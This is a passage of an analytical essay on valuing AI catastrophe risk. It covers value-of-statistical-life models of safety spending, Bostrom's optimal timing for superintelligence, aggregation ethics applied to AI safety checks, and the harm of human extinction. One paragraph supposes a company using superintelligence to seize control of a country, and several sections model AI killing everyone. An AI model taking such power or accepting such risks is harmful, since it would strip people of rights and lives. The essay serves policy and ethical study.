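The level of the minimums is also debatable. London and Heidari let it vary with a person's characteristics, because some disabilities are so severe that nothing could bring the person up to the usual level. That is realistic, but it could weaken the claims of the people AI might help most. If a new device let someone who had never spoken hold a conversation, her minimum should presumably rise. A company that later switched the device off would then have taken away something she was entitled to.

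## How do economists price the risk of an AI catastrophe?

London and Heidari refuse to put every part of a person's life on one scale, whereas economists doing cost-benefit analysis routinely use money as that scale. They estimate how much people would pay to get each good effect of a policy and to avoid each bad one, and they favour the policy if the benefits exceed the costs. Under this rule, known as the Kaldor-Hicks test, the winners must gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The method uses the aggregate-welfare conception of harm, with dollars standing in for well-being. To apply it to a catastrophe, an economist needs a dollar figure for the loss of life.

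### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a chemical in the water gives each of a town's 10,000 residents a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the chemical would prevent one death on average. The $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing one resident's payment by the cut in her risk gives the same figure:

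$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000.

Each resident has decided only how much a small gain in safety is worth to her, not what her own life or a neighbour's is worth. Nobody knows whose life the payments would save.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways economists find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. They can ask people, or they can observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Figures for poorer countries are usually lower because people there have less to spend.

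### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to extinction. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making that AI safer. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. But spending may remove only part of the risk, so Jones builds a model to work out how much to spend.

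A typical person divides her income *y* between consumption and mitigation, meaning spending that reduces the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as her mitigation spending *x* rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth *V*. She chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*,

where *u* is the well-being she gets from consumption and *β* is a discount for the delay. She should keep raising *x* until another dollar of mitigation would do her no more good than another dollar of consumption. At that point,

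*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*,

where *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation. The three factors on the right are:

- *η*, the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent
- *δ*, the risk of extinction
- *v*, the value of the rest of her life, as a multiple of what she consumes in a year

Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a VSL of $10 million makes *v* about 180. For a cautious estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 per cent by 180 gives 1.8 per cent, so it could be worth spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

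Jones then solves the model with fuller assumptions. In the baseline case, the risk without mitigation is 1 per cent, no amount of spending can remove more than half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The 15.8 per cent is far above 1.8 per cent mainly because the effectiveness of spending is assumed to be 0.275 instead of 0.01. That assumption is probably the first one to question if the result seems implausible.

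| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

The 15.8 per cent is what people alive today would pay to protect themselves. Only the last row gives any weight to future generations. There, Jones adds as many future people as are alive today, which nearly doubles the spending. How much their lives should count is a separate moral question.

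Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from set ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the initial risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth in the baseline case. It would buy 60 cents' worth if the removable share of the risk were one-fifth as large, and 30 cents' worth if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent. A government has to choose one level of spending without knowing which run resembles the real world. The best level for that decision may differ from the average of the best levels in each run, so the average of 8.1 per cent is not quite a recommendation.

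Jones compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The comparison shows that people will accept large costs to avoid dying, but Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. Even 1 per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

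### Would an ordinary government analysis agree?

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the standard methods of US agencies. They propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

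1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.

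About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or future people. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit the evidence about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious figures, the package would stop being worthwhile if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. This leaves little room for error, although their other cautious assumptions are deliberately harsh. At most about $10 billion of the money would go to AI, so the calculation supports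 preventing catastrophes in general better than spending on AI in particular.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to use the cost-benefit argument instead of the longtermist one. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it from office. Cost-benefit analysis seldom justifies making people pay much more than is in their own interest. Shulman and Thornley think policies based on it would still reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as longtermist policies would.

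In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture that the Australian Treasury published in May, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh explains why markets don't invest enough in AI safety, even when it is worth the cost. A company keeps the profits from a more capable model, but most of the benefit of a safer one goes to other people. Similarly, each country gains from other countries' precautions and can hope that they will pay for them. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a disaster.

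### The same reasoning in favour of superintelligence

In a 2024 paper, Jones instead asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to get the benefits of AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the answer as being that explosive growth is worth the risk only if extra consumption stays valuable as people get richer, or if people expect to live much longer.

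In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who spent years warning about extinction, concentrates on longer lives. He considers AI capable enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only people who already exist, and measures outcomes in years of life, not dollars. He assumes these people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.07 per cent, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and they could expect to live about 1,400 years.

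In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does, and a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The threshold depends heavily on the success of the new medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same reasoning would justify a risk of at most 33 per cent.

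"Now or never" is an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom's next model allows a delay while researchers make the technology safer. About 2.5 per cent of the people waiting die each year, but each year of delay also lowers the risk at launch. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance. The table applies Bostrom's formula to an initial risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay | Risk at launch |
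|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Very slow progress favours launching at once because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The longest delays are best when progress is moderate and the initial risk is high.

Bostrom then makes several other changes:

- If people care less about years in the distant future, they should usually launch later, because most of the gain is centuries away.
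- If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, they should launch sooner.
- If each extra year matters less to someone who already has many, they should be more cautious, though not dramatically so.
- If safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, they should develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.
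- If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, they should launch when it passes and wait when it fails.

Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, supports risking an AI launch sooner, although it seems a cautious way to rank most harms. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them would die while waiting.

Bostrom offers this analysis as one perspective. He leaves out future generations and says it does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, for example by moving development into secret military programmes.

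Bostrom's results are compatible with Jones's. Both analyses count only people alive today, and a society could spend a tenth of its income on safety and still launch within a few years. If that spending reduced risk as well as Jones assumes, Bostrom's best launch date would be earlier in many cases.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, does not think the caveats are enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, because policymakers may act on it. He also thinks the models misrepresent what people want, because most people care about future generations and few would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström has no survey to support this, but it would be surprising if many people wanted to take the risks in the table.

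Another difficulty comes from a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Killing 32 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then be as good as taking a 32 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would call the first option mass murder, but someone who cares about humanity's survival might think the second is even worse, because it could leave nobody alive.

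### How reliable are these prices?

The VSL is estimated from small risks, so it is a poor guide to large ones. A woman who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death can't pay $5 million to avoid a 50 per cent risk, and she might not accept such a risk for any sum. The 1 per cent risk in Jones's baseline is a hundred times the risk in the water example. His model partly allows for this, because each further dollar a person gives up hurts her more than the last, so spending never takes all her income. But it still starts from a VSL of $10 million, which is based on people's attitudes to small risks.

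Extinction also differs from 8 billion separate accidents. Someone who buys a bicycle helmet assumes that her children and friends will be alive whatever happens to her. She might pay much more to prevent a disaster that kills them too. However, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people become more impatient when they take the risk of extinction seriously, because they may not live to enjoy what they save. A greater danger could then make them less willing to invest in preventing it, which is a problem for a method that measures the value of safety by what people will pay.

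The estimated cost of human extinction depends heavily on the method. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts it at $543.5 trillion, the midpoint between $487 trillion (all the wealth in the world) and $600 trillion (based on valuing a life at $50,000). At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would cost $82,000 trillion, about 150 times the playbook's figure.

The probabilities are also uncertain. Jones's 1 per cent is a benchmark, and Shulman and Thornley start from one philosopher's estimates. In a survey that Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but these were also guesses. The effect of spending is even less certain. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. A commenter on *AI safety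 remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, worries that a sudden $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. If so, the best amount to spend in this way would be zero, whatever the value of a life.

Economists reply that a government has to decide how much to spend anyway. If it spends nothing, it is still acting as if the risk were small or spending would not reduce it, and a calculation at least exposes these assumptions to criticism. Leigh accepts that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction as an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, but thinks that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to judge how much is at stake. He also argues that uncertainty is a reason for more caution, since nobody could learn from extinction and try again. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it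 is less useful for choosing between spending 1 per cent of GDP and 16 per cent, or for deciding what to spend it on.

### The dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis also breaks down if the expected loss is infinite. Suppose there is a one-half chance of losing $2 trillion, a one-quarter chance of losing $4 trillion, a one-eighth chance of losing $8 trillion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 trillion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probability instead fell by three-quarters each time the loss doubled, starting with a one-quarter chance of losing $2 trillion, the expected loss would be only $1 trillion. The first distribution has what statisticians call a fatter tail, because its probabilities fall more slowly as the losses grow.

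The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009) that catastrophes can have fat tails when nobody knows enough to set a limit on the damage. New evidence may not solve the problem, because some doubt about how the system works remains. If people are also strongly averse to risk, the expected loss can be infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. It would mean that almost any sacrifice to reduce the danger is worth making, or that the amount worth sacrificing depends on where the economist cuts off the tail.

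The climate economist William Nordhaus stressed that the theorem holds only with fat tails and strong risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

The theorem doesn't undermine Jones's calculation or Shulman and Thornley's, because both count only the deaths of people who are alive or soon will be, and give each life a finite value. The total loss is therefore finite, as long as nothing worse than everyone's death is possible. An economist who counts an unlimited number of future people removes that limit, so the theorem is a more serious problem for some longtermist calculations.

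### What has no price

An AI catastrophe could also take away people's rights without killing anyone. Suppose a company used superintelligence to take control of a country and then kept everyone healthy and well fed. The citizens would lose their right to take part in government, but an analyst has no wage data or smoke-alarm sales from which to calculate the price of that right. If she leaves the loss out, the takeover could appear as a gain. Leigh mentions extreme concentration of power as a danger of superintelligence but does not price it. An economist could ask people what they would pay to keep their vote, but their answers would depend on how much money they have, and a right is supposed to belong equally to rich and poor.

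A related problem is that workers whose wages are used to estimate the VSL agreed to take a risk in return for money, while most people exposed to a dangerous AI system have not. The expected number of deaths is the same whether or not people consent. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. On the rights-based view, even a majority might not be enough, because one person's consent doesn't waive another's rights.

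An economist can deal with some of this by reporting certain losses separately from the total. Gan does this with the risk of catastrophe. In one scenario, the risk is 75 per cent if a developer advances its models at full speed and 8 per cent if it works on safety first, but working on safety first loses customers 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Because Gan doesn't convert the risk into dollars, people choosing between the two policies can compare the reduction in risk with the loss to customers without first agreeing on the dollar value of a life.

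## Can small harms to many people outweigh a grave harm to a few?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up losses of every size, so enough small ones can always outweigh a death. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells the best-known example, which comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of people watching a World Cup match.

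If each viewer's annoyance counts for something, enough viewers would justify leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon thinks no number of viewers would justify it.

### Arguments against adding

Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People may object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't pool their objections. The more a person stands to lose, the stronger their complaint. The decision-maker compares complaints one pair of people at a time and avoids the option that gives someone the strongest complaint. A viewer's complaint is much weaker than Jones's, however many viewers there are.

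*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives two arguments for this approach. The first is the separateness of persons. If a million people are each annoyed, nobody suffers a million annoyances, so nobody has a complaint equal to the total. The second is respect for whoever stands to lose most. Weighing people's enjoyment of a football match against Jones's agony seems not to take his suffering seriously.

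The separateness argument may also imply that there is no reason to save two strangers over one, since nobody suffers two deaths, yet most people would save the two. Scanlon replies that the second stranger could complain if a rescuer treated the case as if she weren't there. But strict pairwise comparison still has odd results when the harms differ in size. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that it would favour saving one person from two broken legs over saving a million people from one broken leg each.

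### Partial aggregation

Partial aggregation is a compromise that adds up some complaints but not others. In the most influential version, from Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), a complaint is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. The decision-maker adds up only the relevant complaints, weighted by strength, and chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total.

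Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether many smaller harms can together outweigh a death. A smaller harm is relevant to death if a person may use his own resources to spare himself that harm rather than save a stranger's life. He may do so to avoid paraplegia, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death. No number of headaches can, because he may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

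Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 per cent gave this pair of answers. Another 31 per cent would save the life in both cases, and about 5 per cent thought enough headaches could outweigh the life. Most of the respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the figures are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

*On limited aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) argues that partial aggregation has trouble staying consistent. Suppose a complaint against death has a strength of 100, against severe impairment 20, and against mild impairment 4, and a complaint counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one it competes with. Ten people facing severe impairment (200) then outweigh one facing death (100). If 30 people facing mild impairment are added to each side, those on the dying person's side count, because they compete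 with severe impairment, and that side rises to 220. Those on the other side compete with death, so they don't count, and their side stays at 200. The decision reverses even though both sides gained identical complaints.

An assessor could instead compare every complaint with the strongest one on either side. Ten people facing mild impairment would then outweigh one facing severe impairment, but adding a dying person to each side would make the mild impairments irrelevant, and the ten would no longer outweigh the one.

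The view can also produce circular rankings. With the same numbers, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, 100 mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, and one death outweighs 100 mild impairments. Tomlin thinks supporters have answered this objection, but Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's answer fails. The view still has defenders, including Mann (2026). Even if circular choices are rational, they are awkward for anyone who has to rank AI risks, because three risks might have no order.

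### Prospects or outcomes?

The harms in these examples are certain, whereas most AI harms are risks. An ex ante assessor looks at how a decision changes each particular person's prospects. An ex post assessor looks at the losses people will end up suffering, whoever those people turn out to be, and gives less weight to a loss that might not happen.

Francis describes a vaccine that would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but give each a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. Judged ex ante, every child is better off with the vaccine, so nobody has a complaint. Judged ex post, about 100 children will die so that others avoid a lesser harm, which seems to rule the vaccine out. This is a problem for ex post views, though one could reply that the vaccine was not in fact good for the children who died.

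### Curran's case

Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for only one of two things. He can fund treatment for ten patients who will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes, and his donation would cut the risk to five in ten million. In expectation, the research would save

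100,000,000 × (0.000001 − 0.0000005) = 50 lives,

which is 40 more than the treatment. Someone who adds up expected losses would fund the research.

Ex ante, the treatment raises each patient's chance of survival from zero to nearly one. The research raises each citizen's chance by five in ten million, so a patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as a citizen's. Pairwise comparison therefore requires Arthur to treat the patients.

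Partial aggregation would help the citizens only if their complaints were relevant. Curran uses a version of Voorhoeve's test to argue that they are not. In the example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. He would run a tiny risk of being killed by a car if he crossed, but it would be wrong to let the child choke to avoid that risk. A tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to a near-certain one.

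Curran argues that the research does no better ex post, because an AI catastrophe would kill either everybody or nobody. The research has a five-in-ten-million chance of saving 100 million people, and otherwise it saves no one. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints against death, each discounted by 99.99995 per cent. If each citizen instead faced a separate risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could then tell the patients that he was letting ten people die to save 50. As things stand, he can't tell them that others will die if he treats them, because he is almost certain that nobody will. Curran concludes that adding up the citizens' complaints would be disrespectful to the patients, and that once again no single person bears the total.

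### Why this is a problem for longtermism

Arthur's choice is meant to model longtermist projects. Longtermists expect at least 100 trillion future people, by one conservative estimate, so a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous benefit. But nobody can control the distant future with much confidence, so most projects improve each future person's prospects only slightly. Even people who face a large risk have only a weak complaint if the project would reduce that risk slightly, because the strength of a complaint depends on the size of the reduction. Curran assumes that future people can have complaints just as living people do, but still finds their complaints too weak. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, also disputes the claim that longtermism fits a wide range of moral theories.

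Curran's argument could count against anti-aggregation as much as against longtermism, so she doesn't conclude that longtermism is false. She suspects that no consistent theory can both protect people like Jones and allow spending on catastrophic risks.

The argument could also count against ordinary disaster planning. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city's ten million people. A government can either protect the city, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or treat one dying patient. The reasoning in Arthur's case favours treating the patient, which is hard to believe.

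She replies that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection because, over many places or many years, it can expect to save somebody. A programme of projects like Arthur's would have to be impossibly large, with two million independent projects needed for even a 63 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. But she admits that a useless project could be justified as part of a good programme.

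The size of the risk also matters. Shulman and Thornley's package against global catastrophes would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, 1,100 times the reduction from Arthur's donation. If crossing the road were that dangerous, Harry might be allowed to stay on his side, and the complaints of people alive today would then be relevant. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that contractualists should generally prefer charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation to work on extinction risk, but concedes that this would change if AI posed a high enough risk to living people and the work reduced that risk enough. The concession matters more for a government than for a single donor, who can usually make only a tiny difference.

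### People nobody can name yet

Francis objects that accepting an ex ante view means abandoning people who are certain to die but whom nobody can yet identify. Suppose Ted will die without help, and so will 800 of New York's eight million residents, who will be chosen by lottery. A rescuer can save either Ted or the 800. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, so on the usual ex ante view, even with partial aggregation, the rescuer should save Ted. It is hard to believe that the rescuer should let 800 people die because nobody can yet identify them.

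Steuwer's version of the ex ante view avoids some of these results. If a genetic trait already determines who will die, that person can object to certain death, even if nobody knows who has the trait. But if who dies depends purely on chance, Steuwer accepts that a government may let one of 40 million Californians die to save another man's leg.

Francis uses the lottery to argue that partial aggregation can support work on catastrophic risks:

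1. The New Yorkers' complaints must be relevant to Ted's, since the rescuer should save the 800.
2. The strength and relevance of one person's complaint can't depend on how many others share it, because that would bring aggregation in by the back door.
3. The complaints therefore stay relevant if the risks are correlated, so that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million die and otherwise nobody does.

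The rescuer should then remove this risk, which saves 800 people in expectation, even if 100 others face certain death. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the research, because 50 expected deaths outweigh 10.

Curran thinks correlation matters because it changes what Arthur can say to the patients, while Francis thinks it doesn't because each citizen's risk is the same either way. I would agree with Francis, except that his alternative lets numbers affect a citizen's complaint. Opponents of aggregation can hardly accept that when they refuse to let numbers strengthen a football viewer's complaint.

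On Francis's version of partial aggregation, a small risk of death is always relevant to a certain death, because a life is still at stake. But the risk can make other people's minor complaints irrelevant only in proportion to its probability. The drawback is that minor harms can sometimes outweigh an unidentified death. If one random Californian will die, it could be right to spare everyone in Texas a migraine rather than prevent that death. Francis compares this to in-flight entertainment. By a rough estimate, pollution from making the screens kills between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should do without the screens.

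### A billion users and a few hundred victims

AI companies face similar choices. Suppose a safety check would prevent 300 deaths a year but delay each of an assistant's billion users by ten seconds a day, or about an hour a year. Each user would pay $5 a year to avoid the delay. If each life is valued at $10 million, preventing the deaths is worth $3 billion a year, or $3 per user. That is less than the $5, so the check fails a cost-benefit test. Whether the other views favor the check depends on who would die.

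| Who would die without the check | Adding everything up | Partial aggregation, ex ante | Partial aggregation, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people the company can already name | Drop the check | Keep it | Keep it |
| About 300 users, struck at random | Drop the check | Drop it | Keep it |
| All billion users, with a yearly chance of 3 in 10 million | Drop the check | Drop it | Drop it |

When the victims are known, their complaints make the delays irrelevant. When errors strike at random, each user faces a risk of 3 in 10 million and prefers the faster assistant, so nobody has a complaint ex ante. Someone judging ex post still objects, because about 300 people will almost certainly die. That objection nearly disappears if the same expected deaths come from a single possible catastrophe. Francis's view gives the same answers as the ex ante column in these cases.

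None of these methods counts the catastrophe as worse than the random errors, and the ex post method counts it as less bad. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is worse needs a further reason, such as the damage it would do to survivors.

The size of the delay matters too. One user's delays can be added together because she experiences them all. Ten minutes a day for 60 years is about five months, and a person might be allowed to refuse to give up five months to save a stranger. Delays of that total length would then be relevant, and a billion users' delays could outweigh 300 deaths even if the company knew the victims' names.

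The ex ante answer is easiest to accept when the people at risk also benefit from the faster assistant, and harder to defend when the victims never used it, for instance if criminals use it to attack hospitals. The usual ex ante view also gives a company a reason not to find out who is in danger, since a complaint is weaker while the victim is unknown. Steuwer's version removes part of that incentive, because users with an existing illness that makes the assistant's advice fatal can object to a near-certain death whether or not the company has identified them.

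## What makes human extinction a harm, and to whom?

Human extinction would involve two losses. More than eight billion living people would die, and everyone who might have come after them would never be born. Most calculations of the harm from an AI catastrophe count only the deaths, and by that measure extinction differs from other disasters only in size.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) separated the two losses by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war causes about 8.1 billion deaths, and the larger one adds only 82 million. Someone who counts only deaths must think nearly all the harm comes from the first 99 per cent. Parfit thought the last 1 per cent made a much greater difference, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain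 habitable for at least another billion years.

Derek Parfit expected two different groups to regret human extinction. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people could have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but would regret the end of science, art and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements probably lie ahead. This second reason falls outside the three conceptions of harm, because if nobody proves a theorem, no right is violated and no particular person is worse off.

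The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a survey in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues put a similar comparison to 1,251 members of the British public, with 80 per cent of people killed instead of 99. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but in the basic version fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 per cent to extinction was the greater one. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about three-quarters when the researchers described a wonderful future for the survivors' descendants. The deaths seem to distract people from the future generations that would be lost, but many seem to care about those generations mainly if their lives would be very good.

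### How many people might never exist?

Longtermists who add up welfare try to estimate how large the future could be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its stars could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that humanity's survival to settle these galaxies matters far more than how soon it does so, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of some decades is small in comparison. Cutting the risk that humanity never settles them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

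*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses a wider range of scenarios, including some in which conscious computer programs count as people.

| Where people live | How long | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital people | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
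| Milky Way, with digital people | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future lives, even if they are very unlikely. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans fill the solar system adds 10¹⁸ expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, but they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust speculation about space travel and digital minds.

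They then assume that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that risk by a hundredth. On these assumptions, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives if the future population matches the lowest estimate, or a trillion lives if it matches the main one. The same $100 spent on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives.

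On the lowest estimate, however, the work on asteroids and pandemics that Greaves and MacAskill examine does less good than the nets. Their case then depends on the figures for AI, which they say lack hard quantitative evidence. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion could remove 0.001 per cent of that chance, $100 would save only 0.001 lives. They consider such low figures unreasonable. They also concede that their argument would fail if each year's delay alone made people's welfare count even modestly less.

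### Is it a loss never to exist?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. Bostrom worked out what this implies in 2003, long before he applied a similar restriction to the timing of superintelligence. If nobody alive could expect to live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty and disease.

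The philosopher Jonathan Glover tested this view with an imaginary pill that makes everyone alive as happy as possible but infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives each living person a well-being of 10 with the pill and 8 without it. Without the pill, a great many future people would also exist, each at 10. Another philosopher, Jeff McMahan, thinks taking the pill makes things worse, and the only people it could be worse for are those who will never exist.

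McMahan supports this with an argument about children. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a child whose life would be miserable is bad for the child's own sake. If a miserable child's interest in not existing counts, a happy child's interest in existing should apparently count too. Roberts accepts that possible people matter but denies that all their losses do. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's loss therefore counts, but the happy child's loss from never being created does not, because she doesn't exist in the outcome where she loses out.

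Her distinction fits the common belief that a couple who decide not to have children have wronged no one. It shows a gap in McMahan's argument, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who already finds the pill appalling, because that person will see no reason to ignore the losses of people who never exist.

### Does a dangerous future lower the stakes?

David Thorstad's objection to longtermism is compatible with the view that more happy people make the world better. Many people who want to give priority to preventing extinction think the risk is very high, perhaps 20 per cent a century. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if the risk stays that high, humanity will probably not last long whatever anyone does now, so there is less future to save.

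His simplest model gives each century of human life a value *v* and a risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

This comes to four centuries' worth of human life if the risk is 20 per cent, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a project reduces the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and those expected to follow. The project is therefore worth

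*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving the risk of extinction is worth half a century of human life however large the risk is, so halving a 20 per cent risk is worth as much as halving a 2 per cent risk.

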